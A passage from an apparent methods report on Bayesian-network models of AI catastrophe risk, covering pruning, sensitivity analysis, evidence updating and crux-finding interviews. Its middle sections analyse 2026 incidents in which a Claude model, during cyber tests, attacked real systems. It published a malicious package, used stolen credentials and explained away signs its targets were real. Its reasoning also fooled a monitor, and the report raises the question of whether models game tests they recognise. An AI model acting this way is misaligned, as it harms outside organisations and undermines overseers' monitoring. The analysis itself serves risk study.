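| W summed out | 7 | 8.9% | Cannot answer | Cannot answer |
| Arrow from W to R cut | 8 | 9.9% | 18.7% | 0.228 |
| Arrow from M to W cut | 8 | 9.9% | 7.5% | 0.5 |

The two cut models give the same P(C), but in one the risk after an incident is two and a half times as high as in the other. A modeller who checked only P(C) would have no reason to prefer either cut. The 7.5% is correct as the probability of catastrophe if someone staged an incident, which is a different question.

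Kjærulff (2013), in *Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian Networks through Removal of Weak Dependences*, uses a safer rule. It scores each link by its mutual information, which measures how much knowing one node tells you about another when certain neighbouring nodes are already known. The method removes the weakest links first and keeps the total score of the removed links to at most 0.001, which limits the error in any probability to about two percentage points. Kjærulff applied it to four real networks, one for diagnosing lymph node disease, two for nerve disorders and one for a water treatment plant. The storage required fell by between 34% and 97%. In the largest network, removing 190 links cut storage from 183.5 million entries to 7.3 million, which made exact calculation possible.

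The link between W and R in the four-node example scores 0.079, about eighty times the total allowance, so this rule would have kept it. The rule protects all of the model's answers because it is not based on any single output. But its tolerance is too loose for rare events, since an error of two percentage points would be far larger than the sceptics' 0.12% in *Roots of Disagreement*.

Kjærulff also warns that the limit is only a rough guide once new evidence arrives. In the four-node example, cutting the arrow from W to R raises the probability that an incident and a catastrophe both happen from 4.5% to 6.0%, an error of 1.5 percentage points. Calculating the probability of catastrophe after an incident means dividing by the 0.32 chance of an incident, which enlarges the error to 4.6 points. The rarer the observation, the more this division enlarges the error. *On Bayesian Network Approximation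 by Edge Deletion* (2012) gives error limits that take the evidence into account, although its method of choosing which arrows to delete does not yet use that evidence.

These methods date mostly from the late 1980s and 1990s and were designed mainly to save computing time and memory. Models of AI catastrophe are usually small enough to compute easily, but expert judgement is scarce. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) is more relevant to this problem because it treats deleting arrows as a way to reduce the number of probabilities people have to supply. Its test for an arrow is how much the rows of the child's table differ when the parent changes. The rows for R are 0.5 and 0.1, so the arrow from W again looks important. The test measures only the effect on the next node, so the modeller still has to check the effect on later nodes.

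### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output depends on each of its inputs. The simplest version changes one input from a low value to a high one while holding the others fixed. With the ranges from the previous section, raising the probability of misaligned AI from 0.1 to 0.5 raises P(C) from 3.0% to 14.9%. Raising the probability of catastrophe with misaligned AI and no restrictions from 0.1 to 0.7 has almost exactly the same effect.

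The derivative is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. A derivative of 0.3 means that raising the input by one percentage point raises the output by 0.3 points. The derivative can differ greatly from one question to another, as six of the example's nine inputs show.

| Input | Value | Derivative for P(C) | Derivative for P(C) after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
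| P(C), M true and R false | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| P(C), M true and R true | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| P(R), W true | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| P(W), M false | 0.2 | 0 | −0.31 |
| P(C), M false and R false | 0 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The chance of an incident when AI is *not* misaligned does not affect the headline figure, P(C), because the example allows no catastrophe in that case. But no other input has a larger effect on the risk after an incident. If incidents are common even without misalignment, an incident is only weak evidence of misalignment. Halving this input to 0.1 raises the risk after an incident from 14.1% to 18.0%, and doubling it to 0.4 lowers the risk to 9.8%. A modeller who removed every input that does not affect P(C) would lose this one.

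The last row shows that P(C) has its largest derivative with respect to one of the two inputs set to zero to keep the arithmetic short. Each percentage point added to that input adds more than half a point to P(C). An analyst who varies each input by a tenth of its value will miss this, because a tenth of zero is zero.

Derivatives also ignore how uncertain an input is. A number that experts know to within 1% may have a large derivative and still contribute little to the uncertainty of the result. Variance-based analysis takes the ranges into account. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which uses a Bayesian network to analyse public attitudes, gives the standard formula for an input X and an output Y:

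S = Var(E(Y | X)) / Var(Y).

Var is the variance, which measures how spread out a quantity is, and E(Y | X) is the average output for a given value of X. S, the first-order Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X. For the two ranges above, the probability of misaligned AI accounts for 47% of the variance and the probability of catastrophe without restrictions accounts for 46%. The remaining 7% comes from their interaction, since a high value of one makes the other matter more.

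Changing two inputs together can have a much larger effect than changing either alone. Suppose two safeguards would each prevent a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the other. The risk is 0.01%. If one safeguard instead has a 50% chance of failing, the risk rises to only 0.5%, so an analyst who varies one input at a time may decide that neither is worth studying. If both have a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 25%. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, address this by treating all the uncertain table entries as extra nodes and varying them together. On a set of benchmark networks, some built from expert judgement and some from data, their measures of importance could differ significantly from the one-at-a-time results.

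First-order shares can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose a war over AI breaks out if exactly one of two rival powers restricts the technology, and each tosses a coin to decide. Learning one power's decision leaves the chance of war at 50%, so each decision has a share of zero, even though the two together determine whether war breaks out. An analyst can catch this by computing a "total" index for each input, which includes its interactions with the others.

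The same formula can rank nodes instead of table entries. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, show how to compute it efficiently even when the nodes are correlated. In the four-node example, M accounts for 23% of the variance in whether catastrophe happens and W for 1.5%. W still isn't safe to delete, because an incident would raise the estimate from 8.9% to 14.1%.

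### Starting with a rough model

Sensitivity analysis is most useful early, when it can direct the modeller's effort. Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis, put it in the first phase of his three-phase "decision analysis cycle", which he described in a 1968 paper (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). In the deterministic phase, analysts build a model with fixed values and vary them to see which variables matter. In the probabilistic phase, they assign probabilities to the important ones. In the informational phase, they work out how much it would be worth to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Howard expected the first phase to take about 60% of the effort, the second 25% and the third 15%.

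Analysts drop unimportant variables as they go because each phase takes more work than the last. Howard estimated that a sensitivity run in the probabilistic phase might need ten times as much computing as one in the deterministic phase, and one in the informational phase ten times as much again. He thought it "very unrealistic" to carry every possibly relevant variable through all three phases. For AI risk, the laborious step is elicitation, which required 50 best guesses from each expert in the ransomware study.

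Howard's analysts also build three models in succession. The first is a crude pilot, which takes perhaps 20% of the effort and serves only to find the most important relationships. Howard compares it to a wind-tunnel model of an aeroplane. A detailed prototype takes about 60%, and the final production model takes the remaining 20%. The final model is good enough when extra work would be equally useful in any part of it. By this standard, a model with forty nodes on cyberattacks and one on whether AI is misaligned is probably unfinished.

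Carlsmith's chain could serve as a pilot model. Raising his credence in either premise 3 (that alignment is much harder) or premise 5 (that power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity) by ten percentage points would add about 1.3 points to his total of 5%. Premise 6, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is already at 95%, and raising it to 100% would add less than 0.3 points. A modeller with time to expand only two premises into networks should probably choose 3 and 5 and leave 6 as a single number.

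This kind of screening can only rank factors that the pilot model already contains. If the pilot model leaves out terrorists, the screening cannot identify terrorism as a subject for further work.

### Fewer parameters or more routes

Jackson and colleagues argue for small models in their report on the 2026 workshop. Their main argument is that doubling the parameters from five to ten raises the number of pairs that could be correlated from ten to forty-five. Modelling those correlations adds more parameters, which may be so uncertain that modelling them doesn't help. Workshop participants also doubted that fine detail is justified when data are scarce. A very detailed model can seem more accurate than it is, while its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A coarser model may be more stable and easier to interpret, even if it gives only the order of magnitude.

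A modeller who replaces one probability with the product of five must estimate each of the five more precisely than the original just to get an equally precise result. Each must be about 2.2 times as precise, in proportional terms, if the errors are independent, and five times as precise if they all go in the same direction. Experts may well manage this for the stages of a cyberattack, where they have records of similar events. They are much less likely to manage it for five sub-questions about the goals of AI systems that don't exist yet.

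The report suggests sensitivity analysis as a partial check on quality. If a parameter can vary widely without changing the result much, an error in it matters less. If the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent. Neither test can show that the model is accurate, and a model that omits most of the danger could pass both.

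The opposite worry is that a model leaves too much out. Touzet and colleagues find that published risk scenarios tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually omit part of the chain from hazard to harm. Jackson and colleagues add that there is no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is complete. Even in cybersecurity, scenarios cover only some of the risks, and loss of control is harder to map because it has no historical analogues.

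Leaving out small routes can produce a large error. Suppose the four-node example had ten further routes, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing catastrophe, and a modeller deleted each one as too small to matter. Together, the ten routes have a 4.9% chance of causing catastrophe, and including them would raise the total from 8.9% to 13.4%. As with Carlsmith's chain, leaving out a route can only lower the estimate, whereas simplifying the steps within a route can raise or lower it.

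Modellers should therefore simplify by cutting detail within routes, not by leaving out routes. A modeller who cannot describe the ten small routes separately should merge them into one catch-all probability, like the leak in a noisy-OR table. In the four-node example, this probability could replace the zeros in the rows where AI is not misaligned. It would be a crude estimate, but a better one than zero.

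### A procedure for pruning

Most of the damage in these examples came from checking a single answer, so pruning should start from a list of questions.

1. *Name the questions.* Write down every probability the model has to provide, the observations that people expect to enter later and the policies they want to test. If two people plan to compare their models, keep the nodes they disagree about. For each question, decide how large an error would be acceptable.
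2. *Answer them with a rough version of the long model.* One person's guesses are enough at this stage. Without them there is nothing to compare the pruned model with, but a full expert panel would use up the effort that pruning is meant to save.
3. *Prune exactly.* Delete nodes that are barren for every question on the list. Sum out nodes that no question mentions, unless this makes the tables longer.
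4. *Make approximate cuts one at a time, and recheck every answer after each.* In the four-node example, this catches the arrow from W to R as soon as someone asks about incidents.
5. *Recheck with all the cuts in place.* Small errors can add up. The SaferAI team's shortcut of skipping attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time can hide at most an 18% increase in the chance of a successful attack if it removes one step, but could hide a more than twofold increase if it removes five.
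6. *Keep a record of what was removed and why.* If the reason was that nobody could observe a node, restore it when someone can. If the reason was that a route seemed too small, add its probability to the catch-all.

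## Updating the model on new evidence

How far new evidence should move the credence in a node depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the node is true divided by its probability if the node is false. In the four-node example, whose numbers are all invented, a serious incident has a probability of 0.6 if AI is misaligned and seeks power (M) and 0.2 if M is false, so the ratio is 3.

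The ratio is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 3 gives 9 to 7:

P(M | incident) = 9 / (9 + 7) = 0.5625, or about 56%.

This is the same figure as in the previous section, where the chance of catastrophe rose with it from 8.9% to 14.1%.

A period without incidents is evidence too. Its probability is 0.4 if M is true and 0.8 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5. P(M) falls to 18% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6.5%. The chance of catastrophe after an incident (14.1%) and after a quiet period (6.5%), weighted by the probability of each outcome (32% and 68%), average to the original 8.9%. Someone who updates on incidents but ignores quiet periods will grow more worried over time whether or not M is true.

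How alarming an event looks matters only insofar as it affects the likelihood ratio. If the probability of an incident without misalignment were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the ratio would be 1.2 and an incident would raise P(M) only to 34%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall slightly, to 8.5%, because the incident would also make restrictions more likely, which would outweigh the rise in P(M).

### Counting the same evidence twice

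A second incident with the same ratio would raise the odds of M to 27 to 7, a probability of 79%. This holds only if the incidents are independent given M, meaning that once we know whether M is true, learning of the first incident doesn't change how likely the second was. A second newspaper report of the first incident should leave P(M) at 56%, because journalists would write it whether or not AI is misaligned, which makes its ratio 1.

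A modeller can also double-count evidence inside the software. Suppose she marks the incident as having happened and, because it was worrying, also raises P(M) by hand from 0.3 to 0.56. The network then multiplies the odds by 3 a second time and returns 79%. The table should keep the credence that people held before the incident.

Real incidents are harder to count. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, one of them leaked its credentials,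 and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already described three of the four cases on 30 July, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed them again on 31 August. A modeller who logged the cases as new events each time they appeared would count each one three times.

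A fifth incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Here the testers had allowed internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The model was again Mythos 5, so a flaw peculiar to that model could explain both this incident and the PyPI upload even if advanced AI in general is not misaligned. If a second incident of this kind has a probability of 0.8 given M and 0.6 otherwise (both invented), it raises P(M) from 56% to 63%, rather than to the 79% we would get by treating the two incidents as independent evidence.

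The number of incidents that count as evidence also depends on the node. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping the year's cases together. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their models to the internet and AISI had done so deliberately. Only OpenAI's case is direct evidence for a node about whether containment holds. Martin thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring, so all the cases count for a node about whether testers monitor their tests.

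### Four nodes and a disputed ratio

Anthropic's assessment contains evidence for and against each of at least four conditions that a larger model might include.

| Node | Evidence of more danger | Evidence of less danger |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mythos 5 got a package published and exploited stolen credentials without human help | It spent most of the run trying to register an account, and PyPI removed the package within an hour |
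| Goals | Models explained away signs that their targets were real and kept attacking | Investigators found no goals beyond the task, no coordination and no concealment |
| Safeguards | Pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this severe | Filters that were switched off for the tests would have blocked the three main incidents |
| Institutional response | The first search for incidents missed one | Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and agreed to an outside investigation |

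People can accept every entry in this table and still choose very different likelihood ratios for M. Anthropic changed its own interpretation. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. On that view, a well-aligned model with the same false belief might have done the same, so the ratio is close to 1. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaint that the company told Congress much the same in a letter it later walked back. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models were reckless.

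Experiments moved the company towards this second reading. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. The researchers also replayed the moment when it committed to the upload, adding signs that the target was real. The model then admitted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because a model that was simply mistaken should have gone ahead less often once it recognized that the target might be real.

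Another set of replays is evidence against power-seeking. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route to the upload, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A system seeking power would have less reason to stop, but it might stop anyway if it suspected a test, so the result is not decisive.

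The definition of M causes further disagreement. During the run, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. One reader will see this as an early form of the power-seeking that Carlsmith describes, in which money helps with almost any objective, while another will see a narrow step towards solving the exercise. A modeller who defined M precisely before the incidents has less room to choose whichever reading suits them.

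The number of opportunities for an incident also matters. Suppose each test run has a 3% chance of an incident if M is true and a 1% chance if it is false (invented figures). An incident in a single run then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Over 200 runs, the chance of at least one incident is 99.8% if M is true and 87% if it is false, so learning only that an incident occurred has a ratio of 1.15. The number of incidents is much more informative, because we would expect about six if M is true and two if it is false. Public records rarely allow this calculation. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants worried about selection effects in incident data, including developers publicising their successes but not their failures.

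Good behaviour in tests can also be hard to interpret. In simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

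This is a disagreement about a likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aligned system passes a test 90% of the time. If a misaligned system passes 30% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment, P(M), from 30% to 12.5%. If misaligned systems can often recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers P(M) only to 28%. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

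### Recording the reason for a verdict

Modellers often receive evidence in the form of someone else's conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

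A modeller who records only that METR judged the risk to be low loses the most useful part of the assessment, which is the reasoning. For example, two hypothetical models of the risk from current systems could both give a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, one because AI is too weak to cause it and the other because safeguards are good.

| | Weak AI, poor safeguards | Strong AI, good safeguards |
|---|---|---|
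| AI is misaligned | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It is capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Risk now | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Risk if the capability figure rises to 0.8 | 12% | 0.5% |

METR's reasoning resembles that in the first column, where the verdict depends on the fastest-changing number. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Task length does not translate directly into a probability of catastrophe, but a July verdict that relied on AI's limited capability needs another look by December. They also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a modeller may not notice when capability is no longer limited.

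A verdict has its own likelihood ratio, which depends on how often reviewers would reach that verdict if it were wrong. Suppose reviewers call the risk low 90% of the time when it is low and 50% of the time when it is high. A verdict of low risk then reduces a 10% credence in high risk only to about 6%. Outsiders often have little evidence besides the verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

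A risk rating of "low" can also hide a trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A modeller should enter these findings separately, because the first is about current risk and the second is about how long that risk is likely to stay low.

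### New numbers or a new structure

Marking an incident as observed changes the model's credences but not its tables. Other evidence shows that a table is wrong. Suppose three serious incidents pass and governments impose no strong restrictions after any of them. That counts against the 0.5 in the example's row for restrictions after an incident. A simple way to revise this estimate is to treat it as if it came from past cases. If it is worth two cases, one with restrictions and one without, the new estimate is one in five, or 0.2. If it is worth twenty, the new estimate is ten in 23, or 0.43. The modeller can use this method only if they recorded how firmly the experts held the original number.

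Sometimes changing a model's probabilities is not enough to account for new evidence. Likelihood ratios can't show when this is the case, because they only compare possibilities already in the model. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1% given M and 0.05% otherwise. The likelihood ratio is only 2, so observing the event raises P(M) from 30% to 46%. But the model gave the event less than one chance in 1,500, so the modeller should suspect that the model is missing a cause.

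Events that don't fit any node are another sign. Cotra notes that after the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety. The four-node example has a node for government restrictions but none for restraint by companies, so it cannot represent these slowdowns.

New evidence can also show that the network is missing an arrow. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the PyPI run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but it flagged about 50% when researchers hid the model's written reasoning from it. The model's claim to be in a simulation had persuaded the monitor too. A network that treats the system's behaviour and the monitor's performance as independent needs an arrow between them, because in this case the biased reasoning that led to the harmful actions also made the monitor less likely to catch them.

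Repeated patches to a model are easier to overlook because each one looks reasonable. A modeller might raise the estimated probability of an incident without misalignment from 0.2 to 0.3 after one misconfiguration, then to 0.4 after the next. A better fix would be to split the incident node into operational mistakes and harmful behaviour by the AI, each with its own probability.

The findings about recklessness call for a similar split in M. The table below divides the four-node example's "M false" into AI that is reckless without seeking power and AI that is neither. The chances of an incident still average 0.2 across those two rows, so the incident alone raises the probability of power-seeking to 56%, as before. Investigators then report recklessness but no goals beyond the task. All the new numbers are invented.

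| State of AI | Before | Chance of an incident | After the incident | Chance of this finding | After the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks power | 30% | 0.6 | 56% | 0.2 | 27% |
| Reckless only | 30% | 0.4 | 38% | 0.8 | 72% |
| Neither | 40% | 0.05 | 6% | 0.1 | 1% |

Together, the incident and the finding slightly lower the credence in power-seeking, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 14.1% to 6.7%. That drop depends on the earlier assumption that only power-seeking AI can cause a catastrophe. If reckless AI also has a 5% chance of causing one, with or without restrictions, the updated chance is 10.3% instead of 6.7%.

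Jackson and colleagues warn that structural choices are hard to revisit once modellers have made them. Revising too freely is also risky, because someone who has already seen the evidence can design a node to fit it. Modellers can guard against this by writing down the probabilities of possible findings before they see an investigation's results. They had an opportunity to do so when Anthropic agreed with METR in September on an independent investigation of the four incidents.

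### Keeping a model current

Touzet and colleagues argue that risk modelling has to be iterative, with updates from evaluations, incidents and attempts to break safeguards. Each version of a model should have a record that separates new evidence, new numbers and new structure, so that readers can understand the updates later.

The split example shows why. Its chance of catastrophe rose from 8.9% in the original model to 10.3% in the revised one, entirely because the revised model allows reckless AI to cause a catastrophe. Without the incident or the finding, the revised model gives 10.4%, so the evidence lowered the estimate slightly, although the two totals alone suggest a response to bad news. Carlsmith's move from 5% to more than 10% cannot be broken down in this way because it came without new credences for his premises. METR (2026) followed better practice in reviewing an earlier Anthropic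 report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It issued two versions of the review, with an appendix explaining the differences.

A log of assumptions should record where each one enters the model and what would be a reason to reconsider it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers a partial template. It divides the case about misalignment into numbered claims and lists limitations. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one limitation is that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Three entries based on the evidence above might look like this.

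| Assumption | Where it enters | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI is too limited to cause a catastrophe | Capability | When a stronger model appears, and every four months in any case |
| Monitors notice reckless actions | Safeguards | When developers change the monitors, or one misses an incident |
| Good behaviour in tests carries over to real use | The likelihood ratio of every test result | When testers find that models can tell a test from real use |

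Such a log also helps when an old assumption turns out to have been false. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time. A modeller with a log could find and recompute every estimate that had relied on those classifiers.

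Modellers should also keep their old baseline estimates of the risk without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become harder to obtain as attackers build AI into their operations. A later team may be unable to reconstruct the baseline, so a dated estimate from 2026, with the evidence behind it, may be the best one available.

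## Finding cruxes by asking people

A modeller who doesn't want to build a network can ask people which questions, if answered, would change their minds. An interview takes about an hour and can bring up considerations that nobody had thought to draw as nodes. It is hard to find out how much each answer would change their views.

### Double crux

The simplest method needs only two people who disagree. They first state the disagreement precisely enough to know what would settle it. Each then lists the claims their conclusion depends on, and they look for a claim on both lists that they disagree about. To test it, each imagines being wrong about the claim and asks whether their conclusion would change. If both say yes, the claim is a double crux, and they can investigate it instead of arguing about the original question.

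In the four-node example, whose numbers are all invented, the two people disagree only about M (misaligned, power-seeking AI). M is a double crux for them because their probabilities of catastrophe, now 8.9% and 0.9%, would both become 29.8% if they learned that M is true and zero if they learned that it is false. Neither can look up the answer, so they have to repeat the exercise on M, searching for something they could check, such as whether AI systems seek power in tests.

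That search may turn up several candidates, some weak and others very unlikely to come true, so the two people need a measure to rank them.

### Value of information and value of discrimination

McCaslin and colleagues provide such a measure in *Conditional Trees*. Let U be the ultimate question, in their case whether AI causes human extinction by 2100, and let Q be a candidate crux. A forecaster estimates P(U), P(Q) and P(U | Q). P(U | not Q) then follows, because the two conditional estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to P(U). The value of information (VOI) for a forecast is

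VOI = P(Q) × KL(P(U | Q), P(U)) + P(not Q) × KL(P(U | not Q), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

The formula comes from the log score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. VOI is the improvement in that score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to Q. The most valuable thing to learn would be the answer to U itself, and an oracle who revealed it would be worth

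−P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U)).

Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average.

A quadratic version is easier to work out by hand. It replaces each KL term with the squared change in the estimate, and the oracle is then worth P(U) × (1 − P(U)). For M in the four-node example, with catastrophe as U, the calculation is

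0.3 × (0.298 − 0.0894)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.0894)² = 0.0186.

The oracle is worth 0.0894 × 0.9106 = 0.0814, so learning M is worth 22.9% of the maximum. This ratio is the first-order Sobol index used earlier to decide which nodes to prune.

The choice of score matters most for small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues, who used the log version in *Roots of Disagreement*, think that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The quadratic score counts the second change as 900 times as large as the first, and the log score counts it as about nine times as large. Even the log score has a low maximum for people who are already nearly certain. The maximum for someone at 0.1% is about a seventieth of the maximum for someone at 25%, so both studies also report scores as shares of the maximum.

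VOI concerns one person. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much an answer should narrow the gap between two people, *a* and *b*. Their disagreement is what *a* would gain by adopting *b*'s estimate if *b* were right, plus what *b* would gain by adopting *a*'s if *a* were right:

D = KL(b, a) + KL(a, b).

The analyst computes D for the two people's current estimates, for their estimates if Q is true, and for their estimates if Q is false. The analyst then averages the last two values, weighting them by a compromise P(Q) taken from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. VOD is the current D minus this average, and dividing it by the current D gives the share of the disagreement that learning the answer should remove. Q is a convergent crux if VOD is positive and a divergent crux if VOD is negative, in which case the two people should expect to disagree more after learning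 the answer.

| Question | VOI for the first person, quadratic | VOI for the first person, log | VOD between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: AI is misaligned and seeks power | 22.9% | 39.3% | 100% |
| W: a serious incident occurs | 1.5% | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| R: governments impose strong restrictions | 0.7% | 1.4% | −3.3% |

The two scores give the same ranking but quite different shares, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same score. The last column also shows that a question can inform one person without reducing the disagreement between two people. An incident would widen the gap between their estimates from 8 percentage points to 12, and a period without one would narrow it to 6. Strong restrictions would narrow the gap to 4 points, but they are unlikely, and their absence would widen it to 9.

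### Twenty-four interviews and 75 questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023 to find candidates for Q. Interviewers usually asked for events that could plausibly happen by 2030 and would greatly raise the person's estimate of the risk. After the interviewee picked the best one, the interviewer asked about later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, to trace a series of increasingly strong warning signs. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

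The team turned the answers into 75 questions that an observer could settle. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each one, and the team used these quick forecasts to help choose which questions should get about 20 minutes of work. The superforecasters then gave careful forecasts on 13 of the 75, and on ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts rated a few questions each.

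Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The popular questions were easy to beat, because users of these sites forecast what interests them and nobody had designed the questions as evidence about extinction.

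The table gives each group's average share of the maximum VOI for six of the interview questions.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from voting, assets, movement, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
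| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and soon practical at low cost | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

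The superforecasters' best question would therefore leave almost 94% of their uncertainty, and the experts' best would leave about 85%. Questions about 2050–2070 would also reduce the experts' uncertainty much more than questions about 2030, by an average of 5.9% compared with 0.63%. The most informative answers would arrive too late to guide policy in the 2020s.

Some of these averages depend on one person. For the second question in the table, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This event accounts for half of that person's total risk (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.05%), and the answer would be worth 25% of their maximum. The other seven people's estimates hardly changed on average. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. But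 with so few people, they could not statistically distinguish any question from the others in its date range.

The first round of filtering may also have removed the best questions for experts. The team asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the experts' views to stand in for them. For 2030, the stand-ins' rankings ran opposite to the experts' own. As a check, the team had included one random question from the bottom half of the rankings, and the experts placed it second among the 2030 questions.

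McCaslin and colleagues think the method's main drawback is the labour it takes. They suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work. There is a little evidence that language models could help. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes a session at a 2023 forecasting conference in which half the room wrote crux questions and the other half judged them alongside questions from a version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, the judges found the model's questions more informative. The trial was very small and covered subjects such as the share of marriages in 2050 that will be same-sex.

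### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's other study looked for questions that would bring two opposed groups closer to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's views much. Some critics thought the participants had not engaged enough.

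Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, in April and May 2023. It had 11 concerned participants, all specialists suggested by Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median concerned participant worked for 31 hours and the median sceptic for 80. Every two weeks, pairs from opposite sides held a moderated call in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, much as in double crux.

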